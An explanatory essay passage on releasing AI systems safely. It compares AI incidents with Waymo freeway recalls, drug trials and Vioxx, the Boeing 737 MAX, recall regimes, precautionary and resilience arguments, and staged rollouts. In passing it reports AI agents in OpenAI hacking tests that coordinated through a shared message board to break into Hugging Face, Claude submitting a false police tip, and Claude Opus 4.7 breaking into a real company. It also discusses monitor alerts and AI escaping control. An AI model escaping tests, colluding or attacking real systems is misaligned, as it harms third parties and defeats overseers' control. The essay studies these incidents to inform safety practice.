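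Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes what happened next. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and the same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Their software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars to update their software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

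In November California barred Waymo from its freeways after further incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, having offered it in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It issued two new recalls on the same day. One concerned freeway driving and covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) attributes the freeway recall to 11 entries into closed lanes and says that Waymo has no final fix. Waymo says that the incidents that led to California's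 ban caused no collisions or injuries (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

By November, Waymo had clear warning, because the same kind of failure had already happened 13 times. Unlike OpenAI in June, it had acted on every warning. But the cars in Phoenix had missed signs on a ramp, while those in the Bay Area had driven between cones. Although these failures are of the same kind, they happen in different ways, so fixing one wouldn't necessarily prevent the other.

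The 13 entries in spring took place on only three days. Waymo's cars share software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next can too, but the fleet may then drive for weeks before encountering a similar closure. Ordinary driving is therefore an inefficient way to find such faults. Testing on a closed course with a hundred different arrangements of cones and signs would probably have revealed more, though nobody outside Waymo can say how many arrangements the company had already tried.

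The Phoenix construction zones were planned, so Waymo could have kept its cars away from them without knowing how the software would misread the signs. Its June repairs included a better system for spotting planned closures, but that doesn't help when police close a lane after a crash. Staying off freeways avoids both kinds of freeway closure, but passengers then lose freeway rides.

### What the firms knew

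The answers for Waymo in this table refer to the failures that led to the ban in November.

| Failure | Had anyone described this kind before? | Did the firm have a warning? | Would more testing time have found it? | Would a known safeguard have limited the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Yes | Yes, from its own testers | Not with the same tests | Yes, a slower release; restoring the old version did |
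| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, but not cooperation on this scale | Yes, from late May | No, the tests caused the harm | Yes, monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere |
| False police tip | Yes | Only general ones | Probably, on copies of web pages | Yes, blocking submissions |
| Waymo cars in closed lanes | Yes | Yes, 13 earlier entries | Perhaps, on a closed course | Yes, avoiding closures or freeways |

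Someone had imagined each of these failures beforehand. The message board comes closest to being an exception, since a firm could worry about one agent escaping without considering that a thousand of them might divide up the work.

Waymo and Anthropic seem to have misjudged how likely a failure was. Waymo knew that its cars could enter closed lanes, but after each repair it considered this unlikely enough to happen again that it returned the cars to the freeway. Anthropic must have known that Claude could submit a form, but let it work on live pages, presumably because serious consequences seemed remote.

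In two cases, people at OpenAI received a warning and decided to continue. In April 2025, the company weighed its testers' doubts against good results and went ahead. In June 2026, its on-call staff knew that agents were moving through the network and let the test continue. However, the people who could have stopped the work in May apparently never learned of that month's sighting.

### Hindsight bias

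All these judgements come from people who know the outcome, and such people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He had students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those he told that the British had won gave it 57%. He told another group that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among students who didn't know the outcome. In further experiments he asked students to answer as if they hadn't heard the outcome, but the bias remained.

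The table offers some protection against hindsight bias because its first two questions require evidence from before the failure, such as a published paper, a tester's comment or a dated alert. But even a real alert, like the one of 27 June, can look more important in hindsight than it did at the time. Suppose OpenAI's staff received ten similar alerts a week, and one in 500 came before a serious breach. Stopping a test for every alert would then mean 500 stops over nearly a year to prevent one breach. If one in 20 came before a serious breach, ignoring the alerts would be hard to defend.

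OpenAI hasn't published this rate or said, in its account of the GPT-4o update, whether testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. The June alert is still strong evidence, because the responders had already investigated it and found agents using a message board to move through the network, which can't have been an everyday discovery. The testers' vague sense that something was off is weaker evidence.

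The table protects less against hindsight in its last two columns, which cover what would have happened if the firm had acted differently. It is easy to pick the right safeguard once the failure has shown where it was needed, and OpenAI's estimate for its improved monitors has this problem. Hindsight can also affect the first column, because almost any failure belongs to a known kind if the kind is broad enough. "Agents cheat" covers the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have led an engineer to check what agents could write on a shared service. "Agents escape from tests" is narrower and would at least have been a reason to monitor the tests.

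An investigator could reduce hindsight bias by taking the records of ten test runs, only one of which ended in a break-in, cutting them all off at the same stage, and asking security staff at other organizations which runs they would have stopped. If they picked out the dangerous run, OpenAI's staff could have done so too. If they wanted to stop eight of the ten, the warning was obvious only once the outcome was known.

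### Failures that never become public

These four failures are also an unusual sample because someone noticed each one and the firm or an authority published an account of it. A retailer whose agent overpays customers without attracting attention has little reason to disclose it.

Incident counts have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database had reached entry 1,627 by the end of July 2026, judging by its *Claude* page, though that number isn't an exact total. That entry describes how Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target in a security test. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the same database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase could mean that AI systems became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that journalists wrote about them more often.

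Entries also range in scale from a chatbot's single odd answer to an attack by 700 agents.

Judging firms only by their public failures can make them look more careless than they are, because when a firm heeds a warning, there is usually no incident to report. Suppose 100 dangerous faults give a warning and ten don't, and firms act in time on 90 of the warnings. The public then learns of 20 failures. Firms had a warning in half of those cases, even though they acted in time on 90% of all warnings.

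Incident databases may underrepresent failures that nobody imagined, because those failures are harder to recognise. Anthropic took more than two months to report one false tip, even though the tip was an obvious mistake once someone looked. The retailer's agent that volunteers refunds might never be recorded at all.

### Imagination, time and warnings

The attack on Hugging Face did the most damage that anyone has measured, and it followed six weeks of warning signs. Most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, since Wijk and his colleagues didn't investigate how the company had responded. But OpenAI faces lawsuits over the attack and has little reason to exaggerate the warnings it missed, so its admissions are believable. OpenAI also had a warning about the GPT-4o update, which reached far more people, although nobody knows how much harm it did. In these cases, failing to act on warnings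 probably did more damage than failing to imagine what could go wrong.

Extra weeks of testing would probably not have exposed the flattery without a new test, and would have given the agents more time to attack. Time still mattered, because a firm has to be willing to stop while it investigates. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that someone had taken control of the shared service. Competition may have made it reluctant to wait longer, but OpenAI mentions no deadline in either of its accounts, and a firm would have little reason to disclose one.

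Waymo is the exception, because it stopped each time but its repairs were not enough. Faster responses wouldn't have solved that problem. Waymo needed to better understand why its cars entered closed lanes, or to limit where they drove until it did.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule for its monitors' most severe alerts. Responders have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, if the alert had counted as severe enough.

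## How medicines, aircraft and cars are released

Makers of medicines, aircraft and cars have worked for decades under rules similar to OpenAI's new rule about pausing a test after an alert. They and their regulators expect some dangers to appear only once a product is in use, so they try to limit how many people are exposed to it at first, watch for harm, and change or withdraw it when harm appears.

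### Drug trials

Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must send animal results and a trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has 30 days to review them and can block the trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. The drug then goes through three phases of trials. FDA's *Step 3* gives the sizes and durations below. The last column gives the chance that a trial would include at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, if everyone in the trial took the drug.

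| Phase | People | Duration | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 1% with 100 people |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 3% with 300 people |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 26% with 3,000 people |

Even the largest of these trials would probably miss the side effect, and doctors who saw a single case might attribute it to chance. If a million people later took the drug, it would harm about 100 of them. Ruling out a side effect at this rate with 95% confidence takes 30,000 patients without a case, by the rule of three. For 99% confidence it takes nearly 50,000, the upper figure in *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*.

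Harms that take a long time to develop are even harder to find. For long-term drugs that treat conditions that aren't life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends testing on 1,500 people, of whom only 100 need to take the drug for a full year. A late side effect that none of those 100 people suffers could still affect up to 3% of long-term users. According to the guidance, "no preapproval database can possibly be sized to detect all safety issues".

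The FDA could demand larger trials, but patients would wait longer for drugs that work. Suppose that each year a drug would save one patient in 1,000 and kill one in 10,000. With a million patients, delaying the drug a year to look for the rare harm would prevent 100 deaths and cause 1,000. For this reason, the FDA accepts smaller trials for drugs for deadly diseases that have no good treatment, and wants more evidence when a drug's benefit is small.

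### Rofecoxib after approval

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how long it can take to act on a danger that appears after approval. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told the US Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken the drug in trials before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR, with 8,000 patients, to find out whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients. That is roughly 20 people compared with four. Either rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them, and Merck favoured the second explanation. The trial couldn't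 show which was right because it had no placebo group. Its patients had rheumatoid arthritis, and the researchers couldn't leave half of them without pain relief.

The FDA received these results in June 2000 and approved a stronger label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it, starting in the eighteenth month. By then more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004) that it had caused nearly 28,000 heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths.

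*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) found that British patient records might have revealed rofecoxib's danger to the heart and circulation by May 2001. The study compared patients' use of the drug in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier periods, so a lifelong habit such as smoking can't explain the difference. Regulators at the time relied mainly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. Such reports miss more than 90% of serious reactions, and they work especially badly for heart attacks, which older people often have anyway.

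But Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew which drug and which harm to look for. An agency that checked 100 harmless drugs against 20 common illnesses, at the usual 5% significance threshold, would get about 100 false alarms. The study's two methods also gave different estimates of the danger. Over the whole period, the risk was 83% higher when patients were compared with themselves, but only 18% higher when they were compared with similar patients. Still, the FDA didn't have to check every drug against every illness, because VIGOR had already shown signs of heart risk.

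Scientists urged the FDA to demand further safety trials, but it asked only for changes to the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. In Kweder's account, the agency made sure that trials already under way monitored patients' hearts, and one of those trials answered the safety question. The FDA generally could not order a new safety trial of an approved drug until Congress gave it that power in 2007.

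Most drugs with newly discovered dangers stay on sale with a stronger warning. About a third of the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a significant safety problem, but only three were withdrawn (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). In Canada, companies withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs approved over two decades (*How safe are new drugs?*).

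### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

An airline can't try out a new aircraft on 20 passengers and then on 300. Manufacturers fly test aircraft first, but catastrophic failures should be so rare that test flights can't measure how often they happen. Much of the case for safety therefore has to come from analysis. In the United States, the manufacturer presents this analysis to the Federal Aviation Administration. The manufacturer's engineers list the ways each function could fail and rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how unlikely the failure must be and how much backup the design needs. The engineers use methods such as failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees to show that the design meets those requirements.

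An error in the class can therefore weaken every later step, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on only one. Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but five seconds later it could push the nose down again.

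Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and move the stabiliser as far as it could. They classed this failure as only "major" because they assumed that pilots would notice at once and correct it. They also had pilots try it in a simulator. But according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), they simulated only the stabiliser's movement and not the sensor fault that could cause it. In a real aircraft, that fault would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude.

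Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, after a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had already identified this failure as a possibility, so listing more failures wouldn't have prevented either crash. In both cases the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

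The same Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but not that he had cut the power, so the next crew didn't know what had saved the flight. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

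A House committee found that competition with Airbus' new A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule on the 737 MAX, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing reassured regulators by pointing to a similar system on a military tanker, although the two systems differed in important ways.

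Boeing used the same assumption about pilots for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed it, so commercial pressure didn't create the assumption. But pressure gave Boeing a reason not to question it, even when there was evidence against it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took about ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic.

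### Investigators who don't regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but can only make recommendations. It doesn't write safety rules or certify aircraft, so it has no approval of its own to defend, which makes it easier for the board to criticise the regulator. After the two crashes, it criticised the FAA's guidance as well as Boeing's analysis, because manufacturers were still using the same process for other aircraft. It made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers test how pilots respond to several alarms at once.

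Boeing couldn't decide whether the NTSB would investigate. OpenAI, by contrast, itself commissioned the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

An investigation helps only if somebody acts on its findings. In December 2018, between the two crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it in March 2019, three days after the second crash.

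### Known and unknown scenarios for cars

Older car-safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor, but a driver-assistance system can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had relied on a safety driver to step in, much as Boeing had relied on pilots.

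*ISO 21448*, an international standard published in 2022, covers this second kind of danger. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car follows a marked lane in daylight | The car misreads temporary signs in low sun |
| **Unknown** | An odd situation that nobody has considered, but which the car handles well | An arrangement of cones that nobody has tried, and which the car would drive through |

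Engineers first look for known unsafe scenarios and deal with them by improving the system or restricting where it can operate. They then search for unknown ones through varied test drives and simulations, and try to fix any they find. The standard requires them to show that the risk from unsafe scenarios still undiscovered is acceptably low, but not that they have found them all. They must also keep looking once the cars are on the road.

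Engineers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often a failure will come from a new scenario, even though they cannot count the unknown scenarios directly. An update can make a scenario unsafe again, so they have to repeat old tests as well as add new ones.

### Recalls

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and no official approves an ordinary car before it goes on sale. The regulator, NHTSA, relies heavily on recalls. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars for free. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall.

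Owners brought in only about 65% of recalled vehicles on average between 2000 and 2008, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Waymo doesn't have this problem because it owns its driverless cars and can update or park them all. But it still needs a repair that works, and in November it didn't have one for closed freeway lanes.

### Medical software that changes after approval

Drugs and aircraft designs change slowly, so a regulator can reasonably ask to review them again when they change. But AI software for reading medical scans might improve every few months, and under the FDA's usual rules, its maker needs a new review for each change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes described in the plan without another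 review.

Under guidance the FDA finalised in 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the maker intends to make. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests will control those risks.

A company that makes software for finding bleeding in brain scans might want to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of bleeds on the new scanner and to do no worse than the old version on existing scanners. It might also require separate results for older patients, since a better average can hide a decline in one group. If the new version fails any of these tests, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to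 look for tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because a plan can't give a device a new purpose.

The retailer could write a similar plan for replacing the model behind its refund agent. It would set the tests and passing scores before anyone sees the new model's results. A firm under pressure to release would then find it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing test. A frontier developer would find such a plan harder to write, because it often can't predict which new abilities a larger model will have, and those abilities may be what its customers are paying for.

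### What these systems depend on

Drug trials, certification and recalls work best under six conditions: the product stays the same long enough to study, it has a defined use, the number of people exposed grows gradually, investigators can trace harm to the product, somebody can recall it, and a regulator can keep it off the market. The table applies these conditions to the brain-scan software, to a general-purpose model that a firm runs on its own computers, and to one whose weights anyone can download.

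| Condition | Brain-scan software | Hosted general-purpose model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Yes, between planned updates | For a while, if the firm keeps each version fixed | The original file is stable, but anyone can alter a copy |
| Defined use | Yes | No, though a business customer can define its own | No, with the same exception |
| Gradual exposure | Yes, hospital by hospital | Yes, if the firm limits access | No, once the weights are public |
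| Traceable harm | Often, by comparing results with later diagnoses | Partly, because the firm can log conversations but rarely sees what users do next | Rarely, because the developer has no logs |
| Power to recall | Yes | Yes, often within a day | No |
| Regulator who can refuse | Yes | Generally not before release, though the EU can order a withdrawal | The same, but a withdrawal can't reach existing copies |

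No product meets all six conditions perfectly. Regulators had the power to stop sales of Vioxx and flights of the 737 MAX, but used it late or not at all. Ordinary American cars reach the public without prior approval. A weakness in one condition matters less if the others are strong, especially if the maker can undo a release.

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas Merck had to get its pills out of pharmacies and patients' homes. But an AI firm has little time to learn about each model. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved early on limited evidence later needed a safety action, and the first typically came 2.2 years after approval. A typical frontier model, by contrast, has lost 96% of its revenue share after one year.

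Heavy use makes up for some of this. When a model has millions of users, a one-in-10,000 failure can show up within hours, provided the harm is immediate and somebody recognises it. More users don't help with a harm that takes 18 months to develop. If a chatbot slowly made some people more isolated, researchers might not find out until the firm had replaced it several times. They would then have to work out whether the newer versions had the same effect.

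A more basic problem is that general-purpose AI models have no defined use. Drug trials test a drug for particular conditions, and *ISO 21448* starts from a description of what the car should do and where. Khlaaf considers it intractable to evaluate the risk of general-purpose models without such limits. A regulator could still examine a few severe dangers that matter in almost any use, such as help with biological weapons, and leave the evaluation of narrower products to the firms that build them. A retailer, for example, can define its agent's job, keep records and switch the agent off, but it depends on the model's developer to keep the underlying version available and to warn it about new faults.

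Downloadable model weights fit these release systems worst. A drug company that finds a danger can stop making the drug, and existing stocks will run out, but copies of a model remain available and users can remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. It can learn from hosting the model first, though people who download it may use it in ways that hosting would have prevented. Publishing weights therefore requires relying much more on evidence gathered beforehand than releasing a drug or hosting a model does.

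### Whether AI is too new

Some people object that nobody understands AI well enough yet for regulators to control it in these ways. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so alien that engineers must reinvent safety. Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious, noting that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems and don't easily fit frontier models. That is a reason to adapt the standards, but the history of car safety suggests that regulators needn't wait for that work to finish before they act.

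For decades, American carmakers blamed crashes on reckless drivers and bad roads. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that car design also determined who got hurt. Less than a year later, Congress passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. It acted before researchers had good national data on fatal crashes, which the government began to collect systematically in 1975. Congress did not require manufacturers to repair defects for free until 1974.

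In 1966 about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, compared with 1.09 in 2013. The law was not the only cause of this improvement. The rate had been falling for decades before 1966, and better roads, better medical care and campaigns against drunk driving also helped. But Congress could require seat belts, collect reports of defects and make carmakers warn their customers without having a complete theory of crashes.

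AI regulators could start the same way, by requiring firms to report and correct serious failures, and then require approval before release for the products that need it most. They have less time than Congress, which acted in 1966, after Americans had been driving mass-produced cars for more than half a century. They would also have to treat downloadable models differently, because developers have no register of users to contact about a defect, as carmakers do.

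## Limited release as a way of learning

American regulators learned much of what they know about car safety from crashes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies usually become safer this way, by trying things, making mistakes and learning to recover from them. Applied to AI, his argument favours releasing a system to a few users, watching what goes wrong and fixing it before giving the system to more.

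### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with *resilience*, "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (quoted in Reason's *Resilience vs. Anticipation*, 2007). A retailer that checks its refund agent for double payments is anticipating. If it also keeps full records, staff who can take over from the agent and money to compensate customers, it is resilient, because these help with almost any failure, including one nobody has imagined.

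Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less prediction but more wealth, knowledge and organisation, so they expect richer societies to be safer. They cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The estimate may overstate the effect of income, since poor health also lowers people's incomes.

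Wildavsky was especially critical of "trial without error", his name for letting people try something only once they know it will do no harm. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "no risk is the highest risk of all". He objected to trial without error because some of the knowledge it requires comes only from trying. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 160 of the refund agent's failures on its first full day would be of kinds missing from the retailer's list. More testing would reduce that number, but some failures depend on what real customers write.

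### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting to learn also has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. Carmakers could easily have changed their designs in 1908, but nobody could predict the air pollution cars would cause. When the pollution became clear decades later, whole industries and cities depended on cars.

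Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and undo it before it does much damage. Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing can't judge how much to spend on it. For example, no carmaker in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody had thought of. A retailer that keeps a hundred people trained to take back the refund email likewise needs some idea of how likely it is to need them. Croy concludes that people can usually predict a technology's effects to some degree and should use what they can predict. So a firm that plans to learn from use still needs hazard analysis, if only to know what to watch for.

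The dilemma has also been less severe in practice than in theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a new technology often causes harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine may produce exhaust that chemists already understand. Governments have had more trouble when the risks depend on how people respond to a technology, or when its capabilities are broad and loosely defined, and both are true of general-purpose AI models.

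### The precautionary reply

Supporters of the *precautionary principle* are most concerned about harm that nobody can undo. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, the most controversial part of the principle is that it reverses the burden of proof. The owner of a new factory has to show that it is safe enough, instead of the neighbours having to show that it is dangerous.

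There are good reasons to put that burden on an AI firm, which decides when to release the system, knows the most about it and earns money from it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and private, while its harms tend to be delayed and shared. If the public had to prove harm before anyone acted, the proof would come only after people had been hurt. Gulf Times' *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence* argues that the precautionary principle would also give weaker voices more influence in a debate that corporate interests dominate.

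Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them. Suppose each release of a powerful system brings large benefits but carries a 1% chance of a disaster from which nobody can recover. The chance of getting through 69 such releases is 0.99^69, or about 50%. Each success may make the next release look safer, and resilience would not help after such a disaster.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky reply that the precautionary principle leaves out the harm precautions can do, as when a rule keeps people from a drug that would have saved them. This is a fair criticism of the version they quote, which San Francisco adopted in 2003 and which doesn't mention costs. It is weaker against the Rio version, which covers only cost-effective measures.

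Wildavsky also agreed with the other side that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner wrote that if the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The two sides disagree about how many AI failures would be unrecoverable and who has to show it. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), compares AI to electricity and the internet. If that comparison is right, societies can recover from most AI failures and learn from them. Someone who expects AI to exceed human abilities and escape human control will expect far more unrecoverable failures.

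### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in stages during 2019. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on ways to detect machine-written text. But a staged release provides this time only until someone else publishes an equivalent system, and two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version in August.

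OpenAI later developed a broader policy called *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models to the public and learning from each one. In 2023 it said that it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its technology, and that gradual progress would give society time to adapt. That is a sound reason to increase capability in small steps, but small steps don't limit how many people are using a model when a fault appears. For example, the flattering GPT-4o update was a small step in capability, and OpenAI released it to ChatGPT's users over two days.

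In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find security flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The UK AI Security Institute had found that it was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6.

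### Giving defenders a model first

Landolt and colleagues used game theory to study when giving defenders a head start helps. In their game, a lab with a new model that is useful to both attackers and defenders can release it to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks early. The two sides then race to exploit or patch the same software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which takes about nine more weeks to reach every user. Attackers can also study a released patch to work out what the flaw was.

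Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model determines the chance of success.

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos, an attacker who finds the flaw independently needs

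1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

and a defender, who needs one more week to ship the patch, takes

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks.

If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes 11.7 weeks, so the defender usually ships first. The attackers' lead is also recent. With GPT-4o on both sides, the same calculation shows defenders taking about 35 weeks and attackers 39.

When attackers and defenders always receive new models at the same time, attacks become about a quarter more frequent from GPT-4o to Mythos, and defenders end up hardly better off. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the lab should give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be with a public release. When they varied the success rates at random to reflect their uncertainty, early access was the best choice in 80%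 to 95% of trials, depending on the pair of models.

The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates from benchmark results while playing five kinds of security expert. With one vulnerability to fix instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. The researchers had no data on what delay costs a lab, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is worthwhile. Their game also leaves out competing labs and theft of the model. In reality, the defenders' advantage would end as soon as a rival released a comparable model to the public.

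A 24-week head start would also be expensive for a lab. If the half-life were twelve weeks and its partners paid nothing, the lab would forgo 75% of the model's lifetime revenue share. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab may therefore choose a shorter head start than would be best for society.

### A staged rollout of the refund agent

The retailer can use small stages to limit the harm from faults that its tests missed. Suppose it first has the agent draft replies to 30,000 customers, and staff check each draft before sending it. At two minutes each, this takes 1,000 hours. If they find no serious mistakes, the rule of three gives a bound on the agent's failure rate of

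3 / 30,000 = 1 / 10,000

with 95% confidence. If the retailer then let the agent answer all 100,000 daily emails by itself, it could make ten serious mistakes on the first day. If the next stage contains only 10,000 conversations, the retailer should expect at most about one.

Staff then review those 10,000 conversations. If they find no failures, the clean record grows to 40,000, and the next stage can contain about 13,300 conversations with the same limit of one expected failure. Each stage can be a third as large as the record before it. After eight clean stages the record reaches about 300,000, and the next stage can be a full day's email. Checking the bound after every stage doesn't weaken the 95% confidence level. The retailer can claim too low a failure rate only if the agent first completes a run of conversations that it had at most a 5% chance of completing without a failure.

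The retailer shouldn't count on eight clean stages in a row. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, someone who knows only the agent's record should give each stage a 75% chance of being clean, and all eight a 10% chance. If a stage reveals a serious mistake, the retailer has to stop and fix the cause. It then has to start a new record for the changed agent, unless it can show why the old record still applies.

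The stages don't save any checking compared with tests before release, but the agent does useful work in the meantime.

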